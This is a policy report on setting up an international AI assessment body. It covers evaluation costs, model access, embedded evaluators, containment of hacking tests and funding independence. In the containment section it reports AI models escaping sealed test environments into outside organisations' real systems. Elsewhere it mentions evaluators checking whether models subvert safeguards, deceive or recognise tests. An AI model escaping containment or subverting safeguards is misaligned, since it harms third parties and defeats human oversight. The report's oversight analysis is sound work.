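The UK AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to the November 2026 version of its *Careers* page. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. The open rule for technical staff has clear benefits, since it lets the institute employ Americans such as Davies. An international body should open every job to all nationalities, but it would need an agreement with its host country to get visas quickly.

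Security checks are more restrictive. The red-team vacancy requires a basic check, with a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Eligibility for that check usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest clearance normally requires ten. An expert who moved to London from Nairobi could therefore start some work at once but might wait two years for permission to do the most sensitive tests.

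An international body has no intelligence service to vet its staff, so it would depend on national governments that do not all trust one another. The Senate bill on CAISI would bar organisations controlled by foreign adversaries from using the resources of CAISI's parent institute, and would exclude China from coalitions on AI standards unless China met certain trade conditions. Under such rules, American and Chinese staff probably could not work together on every test, even if they had the same employer. National institutes could run the tests that require secret information on weapons, and the body's own teams of mixed nationality could run the rest. All the body's staff should pass the same basic check of identity, employment and criminal record, whatever their nationality.

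Opening posts to all nationalities will not be enough to recruit experts from outside rich countries. The large number of applications for the UN Panel shows wide interest in assessing AI, but not how many applicants could test a frontier model. Experts can gain experience testing unreleased models only if someone gives them early access. The body could offer paid one-year fellowships with training in evaluation, and avoid requiring experience that only developers and wealthy institutes can provide. At the IPCC's average cost per post, six fellowships would cost about CHF 1 million a year.

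Permanent recruitment could also harm the countries it is supposed to include. If a country has three people who can evaluate AI models and an international body moves one of them to Geneva, the country loses a third of its expertise. A half-time appointment would let that person keep teaching and advising the government at home. Some confidential work would still require travel to a secure office, which the body should pay for.

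## Provide computing power, tests and access to models

Even a well-staffed body can do little without models to test, good questions and a safe place to run the tests. Running a test usually costs less than designing it and interpreting the results. The body cannot buy the most useful forms of access to models, and developers can withdraw nearly all of them.

### One test from start to finish

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a test of whether AI models could solve 68 of the many hundreds of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), nobody had solved any of the 68 by August. Epoch AI published its method, prices and failures, so each step is easy to follow.

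Epoch first had to obtain the models. It tested five, including a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released.

Next, Epoch had to choose and check the tasks. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 open ones (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Epoch also needed each problem in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. A public library already had 50 of the statements, so Epoch used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations. A mistake in translation could let a model solve an easier problem than the one Erdős posed.

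Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test harness that Epoch built on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. The harness gives the model a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

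Epoch did not need to compare the models with people, because no person had solved the problems, and software marked the answers. This made those two steps unusually easy. A test of whether a model helps novices with biology, by contrast, needs human participants, and experts to judge what they produce.

The last step is to report the uncertainty along with the score. Astra solved two of 68 problems, or 3%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. If the next model solved four, it might be better than Astra or the difference might be due to chance, which readers could not tell from the 3% alone.

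Epoch will also have to maintain the test. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch plans to exclude these problems when it compares models trained after the solutions appeared, so the test could lose a quarter of its questions about two months after publication.

### What the runs cost

The cost of running a test is the number of models, times the number of tasks, times the number of repeats, times the cost of one run. Epoch's test had 68 tasks, each run once with a budget of $300, so testing one model could cost at most $20,400. Epoch spent roughly $20,000, because nearly every run used its whole budget. Testing all five models could have cost up to $102,000.

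Running a test several times costs more, but makes it less likely to miss a problem the model can solve. METR ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. At that rate, testing one model on the Erdős problems would cost up to $163,200. In further attempts outside the official test, Astra solved one problem in only one of three tries. If its true chance was one in three, a single run would miss the solution two times out of three, and eight runs would miss it about 4% of the time. On another of its tests, Epoch compromises by running each problem four times, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). Four runs would miss Astra's solution about 20% of the time.

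The spending limit matters just as much. Astra solved two problems in the official run and five across all its attempts, some of which had larger budgets and different set-ups. The official run cost about $10,000 per solved problem, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Each solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so Astra could not have found them within the limit. A limit keeps the evaluator's bill predictable, but a criminal group or a state need not follow one. A body that tests for severe risks should publish its limit next to the score and run a few of the most important tasks with a much larger budget.

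Most other published prices are lower. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or $1.84 a run. Their shared harness cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The table adds prices for general and programming tasks from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) and *EarlyEval* (2026), and for more specialised tasks from *ResearchGym* (2026), *Risky-Bench* (2026) and *Video2World* (2026).

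| Source | Test | Use of models | Other computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | One agent on eight benchmarks | $800 (median) | Not given |
| Hugging Face | One frontier model on GAIA, a test for AI assistants | Up to $2,829 | Not given |
| *EarlyEval* | The costliest of three models on SWE-bench Multimodal | Over $2,200 | Not given |
| *ResearchGym* | One agent on AI research tasks | Over $300 | $360 |
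| *Risky-Bench* | About 1,000 safety runs with one model | $50 to $500 | None |
| *Video2World* | Nine agents on 222 simulation tasks | $9,700 | 286 processor-hours |

Some of these prices are rough. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At the prices and token counts in *Risky-Bench*, testing the most expensive model would have cost $1,050, about twice the published estimate. The choice of agent set-up can affect the cost even more. Hugging Face describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups. A body should therefore try a few tasks with each set-up before running a full test.

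Hacking tests can use far more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Evaluators gave a model five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, this task would cost up to $2,500 per model.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running frontier benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Models of a given quality became much cheaper over the same period, but the best results took much more computing. For example, if the price of computing falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the record score costs ten times as much as before.

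At these rates, a test that costs $800 today would cost between $2,400 and $14,400 next year. After two years, the range would be $7,200 to $259,200, which is too wide to budget for. It makes more sense to fix an annual sum for model use and decide each year which tests to spend it on.

### Comparing models with people

To calculate time horizons, METR needs to know how long tasks take people. Of the 228 tasks in its collection, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The evidence on how long people take is therefore weakest for the long tasks that matter most for the newest models.

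METR averages the measured times of people who succeed at a task. These times are probably too long, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because participants know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. A model that completes an "eight-hour" task may therefore be doing work that would take a specialist less than eight hours.

To time three successful attempts at each of the other 26 long tasks, METR would need at least 624 hours of participants' work. If half of all attempts failed after the same amount of time, the total would be 1,248 hours, and paying participants $100 an hour would cost about $125,000. As models improve, evaluators will need longer tasks. If each task took a working month of 160 hours instead of eight hours, the same exercise would cost about $2.5 million and might not finish before the next few frontier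 models came out.

A competition can be cheaper for short tasks. In March 2025, Epoch received $70,000 to improve its FrontierMath test, partly through a tournament that measured how well mathematicians did on some of the problems, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025). But few people would give up a month for a tournament, so participants for long tasks would mostly have to come from the small group of experts whom the body, the institutes and the developers all want to employ.

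Measurements of how long people take to do a task stay useful when a new model comes out. If ten institutes agreed on a set of tasks and each timed people on a different tenth of them, all ten could use the results for every model they tested. An international body could organise this for little money, but it would have to keep the tasks secret.

### Reading what the model did

Evaluators read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, to find out whether it solved a task, cheated or failed because the software broke. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues would take 5,433 hours. At the $350,000 that IFP estimates for a technical post at CAISI, this would cost $1.1 million, about 28 times as much as the runs. Reading a random sample of 5% would take 272 hours and cost $56,000, still more than the runs.

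AI tools can search transcripts much faster than people can, but they miss things. Researchers from METR and another non-profit had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. People should therefore read every transcript that supports an important finding, and a random sample of those that the tools classify as harmless.

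The next table shows the estimated cost of a new safety test with 68 tasks, the same size as Epoch's. Staff time costs about $206 an hour, which is IFP's $350,000 divided by 1,700 working hours.

| Step | Assumption | First model | Each later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and validate tasks | 4 hours per task | $56,000 | None |
| Build the harness | 4 weeks for one engineer | $33,000 | None |
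| Run the model | One run per task, $300 each | $20,400 | $20,400 |
| Compare with people | 3 people per task, 8 hours each, $100 an hour | $163,200 | None |
| Read the transcripts | 1 hour each | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Analyse and write up | 2 weeks for one person | $16,500 | $16,500 |
| Total | | $303,000 | $51,000 |

Using the model accounts for 7% of the cost of the first test and 40% of the cost of testing each later model. Sharing tests therefore saves more than negotiating cheaper access. If another institute had already built and validated this test, the body could run it on a new model for about a sixth of the full cost.

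### What each kind of access allows

Money buys ordinary access to a model, but many questions about risk require more than that.

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid public access | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | The developer, by closing the account or retiring the model |
| Donated credits | The same, at less expense | The donor |
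| Early access | Which risks are visible shortly before release | The developer |
| Access to internals | Whether safeguards hide an ability, or the model recognises a test | The developer, unless the model is open for anyone to download |
| Evaluators inside the company | How the developer trains, monitors and uses its models | The developer, within the terms of a contract |

With paid public access, the developer does not choose the questions, which is a great advantage. A body could use this access for most checks on published results. But the developer's terms of use may forbid some tests of hacking or biology, and the results come too late to influence the model's release.

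Donated credits save less money than they seem to. Credits to run all five models on Epoch's test would have been worth at most $102,000. A body that relied on donated credits might also hesitate to run a test the donor disliked. It would do better to pay for ordinary use itself and accept credits only for unusually expensive experiments, naming the donor in the published results.

Early access is usually short. In 2025, the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some evaluators received versions without filters or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so they could look for abilities that the safeguards normally hide. Three weeks is much less than the eight weeks the earlier estimate allowed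 for a thorough test. A team with three weeks would need a finished harness before the model arrived and would have to drop any experiment requiring new tasks.

Even generous access just before release can come too late. Developers use new models internally for months before then, and a model may cause harm during that time. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Outside evaluators cannot judge these procedures by sending questions to the model.

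### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same, but the two companies have since acted differently from each other.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings.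 It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

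OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and early versions of models. But each assessor gets access only for its own project. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, which looks more like consultancy than independent assessment.

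Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour and examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about the internal model. Only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so governments would not learn about a danger in that model from Transluce.

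Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how restrictions on conversations can limit a report. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of another AI safety group, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

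OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen access over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. He seems right on both points. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Gyges rejects even Anthropic's version because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The last objection applies to every voluntary agreement. However, METR can tell the public about the limits on its work, and a developer that expelled it after a critical report would attract a lot of attention, so METR has some influence but no guarantee of access.

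Such arrangements would also be expensive for an international body. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two full-time equivalents, or about $700,000 at IFP's rate. Developers have discussed protecting their secrets by barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Under that rule, placing six people in each of five companies would take up 30 of a testing body's 40 technical staff.

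A smaller body could concentrate on specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. An assessment body could ask each developer for the same few claims, send two people to check the most important one, and publish the answers side by side. It should also copy Transluce's plan to report what it asked for and what the company refused. Listing refusals costs almost nothing and shows governments where evidence is missing.

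### What the law adds

The European Union has powers that an evaluator with a contract lacks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, or to check whether the developer has followed the rules when the developer's documents are not enough to judge. It can appoint independent experts for the work and demand technical access, including to source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

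The EU also has a voluntary code for developers. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From January 2028, the US state of Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits and publish summaries. These audits will examine whether developers comply with their obligations and may include few new tests.

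An international body has no such powers, but it could ask the Commission to appoint some of the body's specialists as independent experts, which would give them access to evidence they could not otherwise get. But the Act's confidentiality rules would limit what they could publish, and governments outside Europe might object to a UN body that depended on European law. The Act covers models that developers place on the European market, so it probably gives little help with a model that a company uses only internally.

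Voluntary contracts will therefore remain important. The body should ask developers for at least six months' notice before they end a contract, and for the right to finish and publish work already begun. A developer could still break the contract, but the body would not suddenly lose its evidence.

### Whose computers to use

An evaluator needs little hardware to test closed models. The developer runs the model on its own or rented computers and includes the cost in the price of each token, so the evaluator's machines only have to run the harness and check the results. At an assumed $1 an hour, the 286 processor-hours in *Video2World* would have cost less than $300, compared with $9,700 for use of the models.

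Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can require much more computing power. A commercial host will run a popular one for ordinary questions, but the body needs processors under its own control if it wants to study the model's internal activity, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or ask questions too sensitive to leave in a company's records. Nobody can withdraw the body's access to a model it has downloaded. METR tested models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, in June 2025 without any company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

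A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the body would need at least 13 to run the model, and in practice probably 16. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 16 processors would cost about $16,000 for two weeks. Retraining the model would take more computing power.

Britain's experience gives a rough price for owning hardware. When the government launched the UK institute in November 2023, it promised the institute priority access to a group of national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 processors, or about $55,500 for each processor and its share of the rest of the system. At that price, 16 processors would cost $888,000, or $222,000 a year if they last four years. Even without counting electricity, buying them would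 be cheaper than renting only if the body used them for more than half of every year. Employing one engineer to look after them would cost more than the processors.

Renting is therefore the better choice for most of the work. The body could rent many processors when an important open-weight model came out and return them afterwards. It would have to reserve them in advance, though, because developers and their customers also want more processors when a major model appears. It should also keep a second supplier, since a cloud company may own part of a developer or sell that developer's models.

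Visiting researchers can use national supercomputers for little or no money, and Isambard-AI is far larger than anything an international body could buy. This arrangement suits a national institute well, but an international body would have to wait its turn, and the host government could end its access or object to staff of certain nationalities. Agreements with two or three countries would reduce these risks. National supercomputers are most useful for planned research on open-weight models, while rented computers are better for urgent tests.

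A testing body might still buy a few processors solely to retrain open-weight models and see how dangerous they are without safeguards. This would create models that nobody should be able to copy, so the body should keep them on disconnected machines or ask a national institute to do the retraining.

### Keeping tests contained

Testing a model's hacking ability can cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In July 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the internet from test environments it had meant to seal off and had entered the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more security staff than an international body could employ, so a new body should expect to make similar mistakes and plan for them.

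Some tests are easy to isolate. Epoch disconnects the model's environment from the network and provides the mathematics library offline. Hacking tests are harder to isolate because the model needs a realistic network to attack. Evaluators have to build an imitation, and one wrong setting may let the model reach real systems. People who didn't build the environment should inspect it before each test. Having two engineers spend a week on each inspection would cost about $115,000 a year for seven tests.

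Somebody should also watch each test and be able to stop it. Software can raise an alarm, but a person has to decide whether the model has left the environment. Having one person at a time watch a 72-hour test would cost nearly $15,000 at the same hourly rate. For a test the size of Epoch's, that is almost three-quarters of the cost of using the model. This supervision would be wasteful for tests on mathematical problems but reasonable for tests of agents with hacking tools.

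The body would also need a plan in case its hacking tests harm outsiders. Many UN organisations have immunity from lawsuits, so a company that suffered a breach might be unable to sue. Before the first test, the body should agree on how it will warn victims and who will compensate them. If it cannot get insurance or a government guarantee, it should leave these tests to national institutes.

Protecting developers' secrets is easier when the evidence stays with the developer. METR's staff work at Anthropic on company computers, so METR does not have to build a secure data centre for that work. But evaluators may not be able to recheck their conclusions after their access ends. The contract should require the developer to keep a locked copy of the evidence for several years and to let the body reopen it if somebody disputes the findings.

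## Raise the money and protect independence

Most of an assessment body's budget pays for staff, so it needs income that will continue for years. A single government or foundation can provide money quickly, but it can also stop paying, and readers may suspect that it influenced the report. Funding sources that reduce these risks take much longer to arrange.

### Where the money could come from

The table compares six funding sources, assuming the body needs $10 million a year. That is a round figure for comparison, not an estimate of the body's cost.

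| Source | Size | Predictability | Speed | Influence over findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions, which states must pay under a fixed scale | Could cover everything | Good if the largest states pay | Years | Governments can bargain over the whole budget |
| Voluntary contributions from governments | CHF 3.8 million to 13.8 million a year for the IPCC since 2010 | Poor | Months | Large donors can threaten to leave |
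| Host government | £720,000 for one Safety Report contract, plus staff | Depends on one government | Months | The host may protect its own institute or companies |
| Philanthropy | Varies with the donor | Usually lasts for one grant | Weeks or months | Donors may have a stake in developers |
| Endowment | Needs about $250 million | Very good | Years | Small once the donors have paid |
| Levy or fees on developers | $10 million from sales of $100 billion, at 0.01% | Good for a levy, poor for fees | Years for a levy | Small for a levy, large for optional fees |

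Assessed contributions can grow even when other UN funding shrinks. Nearly 200 countries agreed a core budget of €81.5 million for the UN climate convention in 2026 and 2027, up 10% on the previous two years, according to ThePrint. The United States' share is 22% and China's is 20%. On the same scale, the two countries would pay $4.2 million of the AI body's $10 million. But a government can choose not to pay, and if the United States did so, the body would lose more than a fifth of its income.

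A host government can move faster. In April 2025, Britain gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competitive bidding, according to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). The Safety Report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. The report's second edition came out ten months later. The risk is that the writers may have to judge tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which is run by the same government that funds their work.

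An endowment would give the body the most freedom. To spend $10 million a year by drawing 4% of the fund, it would need $250 million, or about CHF 200 million. The IPCC has taken 36 years to raise that much from all its donors. A new body is very unlikely to raise it before it publishes anything.

A levy is attractive because the companies that create the risks would pay to assess them. At 0.01% of sales, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would owe only $50,000. An international body cannot tax anyone, though, so national governments would have to pass laws, collect the money and hand it over. Fees for each test would be easier to introduce, but a developer that disliked the results could go to another tester. The body should therefore accept a levy but refuse fees for tests.

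Voluntary contributions from several governments are the most realistic way to fund a body that has to start within a year or so. Philanthropy could add to them.

### The UN Panel's finances

The UN Panel began with no budget of its own because the General Assembly had told the UN to support it within existing resources. Resolution 79/325 also invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector, on condition that the contributions were public. The wording does not exclude AI developers, so OpenAI or Google could apparently give money to the Panel that assesses their models.

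According to the UN transcript of a February 2026 press conference, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting told António Guterres that "there are no resources" and that the UN itself expected to run out of money in July. He asked how such a system could support the Panel. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the purpose was of global interest, but he named no donor or amount. He also said he expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. Asked whether the United States would pay, he answered that "obligations are obligations".

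Recent UN budgets gave little reason for his confidence. Guterres had asked for $8.5 million in 2025 to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact but covers far more than AI. Governments approved $2.9 million and seven posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. If the Panel's secretariat amounts to nine full-time staff, as estimated earlier, and each costs as much as the IPCC's average post, it needs about $1.9 million a year, two-thirds of what governments approved for the whole Pact.

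Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the Panel, but Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel's preliminary report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from in-kind support. They found it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI power depended on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The UN does not appear to have published these details since, or a separate 2027 budget for the Panel.

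The details of funding matter partly because UN offices compete for the same donors. Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that this competition leads the offices to fight over mandates and lobby governments against one another. A gift to one office for its work on the Panel could therefore strengthen that office's control over the Panel. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and putting a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital office.

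Fundraising is harder while the Panel's future is uncertain. The General Assembly may decide that future in the 2027 review, so a government asked in 2026 for a four-year pledge could reasonably reply that the Panel might not exist that long. An early decision to renew the mandate would cost governments nothing and help the Panel raise money.

### Donors with links to developers

On 25 September 2026, Ahmed reported links between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise a harder problem than missing amounts. According to his headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The admission is serious for a body whose value depends on its independence, but it does not show that a donor changed a finding. A conflict of interest concerns a person's position, and identifying one under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), for example, involves no judgement on whether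 the person can still act objectively.

The conduct of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that it goes easy on OpenAI. Four days before Ahmed's article, the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions" about how developers train agents. The Panel also criticised the neglect of basic cybersecurity.

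However, criticism of OpenAI does not rule out other kinds of influence. A donor who worries about AI safety might welcome such a brief, and would be more likely to affect which subjects the Panel studies than what it concludes about them. Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the preliminary report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this matched the research interests of some prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. Linking the choice of subjects to donors would be speculation, but the Panel could make donor influence easier to check by publishing who proposed each subject and which subjects it rejected.

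### How the IPCC's income fell

The IPCC's finances show how much damage a donor's withdrawal can do and how long savings can mask the damage. In the first half of 2025, its trust fund received CHF 1.17 million and spent CHF 2.92 million. According to the IPCC, the income came from ten countries, two international organisations and a foundation. An opening balance of CHF 18.25 million covered the difference, so the work continued. Donors gave about CHF 2.6 million more in the second half. A body that relies on voluntary contributions needs savings even in a good year, because much of its income arrives late.

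The United States has been by far the largest donor, giving CHF 56.1 million between 1989 and June 2025, or 27% of the total. In 2024 it gave CHF 1.445 million, also 27%, but by the end of June 2025 it had given nothing for that year. Total contributions in 2025 were about CHF 1.5 million lower than in 2024, a fall almost equal to the American contribution in 2024.

Other donors had coped with a loss of American funding before. The United States supplied 45% of contributions to the IPCC in 2016 and nothing in 2017. Recorded contributions from other donors rose by CHF 2.2 million in 2017, more than the United States had given the year before, although some of this was promised for later years. Other donors did not make up the shortfall in 2025. One likely reason is that the European Union's contribution had already fallen from CHF 3.15 million in 2023 to less than CHF 40,000 in 2024.

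In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other international organisations, which his administration called "a waste of taxpayer dollars", according to Gript. The United States had already missed a payment to the IPCC, and the withdrawal made the loss of funding lasting. In 2025 the American government had also dismissed the researchers writing its own National Climate Assessment, a report on the effects of climate change in the United States. It could stop that assessment because it controlled the whole process, but it could not stop the IPCC's because other governments and employers pay for most of the authors.

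The withdrawal also threatens the technical support unit of Working Group III, which the United States had helped to host. The IPCC's budget does not show whether its new spending on the unit's staff in Malaysia replaced American support. An AI body should ask each host to promise at least a year's notice before withdrawing, so it has time to move a unit or find the staff new employers.

The IPCC calculates that its savings will fall below CHF 5 million in the second half of 2027 and run out by the end of 2028 if contributions stay at the 2025 level of CHF 3.8 million and its normal programme continues. The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million to close the organisation in an orderly way if necessary. To finish the seventh assessment and keep that reserve, the IPCC needs at least CHF 5.8 million a year, 52% more than it received in 2025.

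People close to the IPCC disagree about how serious this is. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* warns that the fund is likely to run out soon without more money or spending cuts. Late-night sessions and extra days of argument could make the busiest part of the assessment even more expensive. IPCC chair Jim Skea told Inside Climate News that there should be enough money to finish the reports by 2029 except in some of the worst cases, and that he had no "existential angst". By June 2026, the IPCC had received 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. That is roughly CHF 2.3 million, about twice as much as in the first half of 2025. Skea's calm seems justified for the current assessment, but mainly because earlier donations left the IPCC with large reserves, which a new AI body would not have.

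### Conflicts among the experts

Limiting donations would not be enough to protect an assessment's independence, because influence does not depend on large donations. Saudi Arabia has given the IPCC's trust fund CHF 16,500 since 1989, all of it before 2010. National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests* reports that a 2026 Guardian investigation of the 223 lead authors in Working Group III found 20 cases of possible conflicts of interest, 11 of them involving authors linked to Saudi Arabia. One author of the chapter on energy systems works for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he holds an honorary post.

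The IPCC's own committee had reported in March 2026 that it found no conflicts among the seventh assessment's authors. The IPCC's narrow definition of a conflict may explain part of the difference. Under its policy, experts have a conflict only if they could gain directly and materially from the report's outcome. Strong opinions count as bias, which the IPCC tries to balance within author teams. The policy also covers only current interests. But a specialist in research ethics told the Guardian's team that the Aramco employee's case would fit even this definition, so the committee may also have applied the rules too leniently.

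An AI body that copied the policy would miss some common situations. A professor who hopes to join a developer next year has no current interest in it. A researcher whose laboratory depends on a developer's donated computing credits may gain nothing personally from a favourable report, but could lose those credits after a critical one. The body should ask about job plans and donated resources.

The UN Panel is more open about employers than the IPCC was in the Aramco case. The United Nations' *Panel Members* identifies Maximilian Nickel as a research director at Meta and Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. According to Kahl, the UN assessed members' declarations of their other interests before nominating anyone and agreed on recusals where necessary, but the public cannot see the declarations. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised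 a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Other governments can't judge whether Ukraine was right without seeing the declarations.

Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. An IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. A searchable database would suit the Panel best, because outsiders could find an omission before the Panel publishes a report.

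Bengio's posts raise a different problem, because his roles are connected but several institutions have to judge them. Besides chairing the Safety Report, he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The project awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for research he leads. The British government says that the board has no part in choosing grants and that the money goes to LawZero, not to him. When a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and whether anyone had stood aside, the government replied without addressing either point. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Each institution may have followed its own rules without considering his other roles.

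The UN could bar experts who have such ties. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends an expert committee whose members have no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would advise through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. The committee's membership rule would exclude the four current Panel members who work mainly for American technology companies. The Panel could easily fill four seats from its 2,600 applicants, but few of them are likely to know how a developer trains a frontier model. Letting a few industry experts join the working groups without a vote on the final text would keep most of their knowledge with less risk to the Panel's independence.

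### What the safeguards cost

Itemised disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. For every gift, the body should publish the donor, the amount, the purpose and any conditions, and give a cash value for donated staff, offices or computing credits. A half-time officer could maintain these records and the members' declarations for about $106,000 a year, based on the IPCC's average cost per post. The body would also lose donors who insist on secrecy, although the UN Panel would lose no additional donors because its contributions already have to be public.

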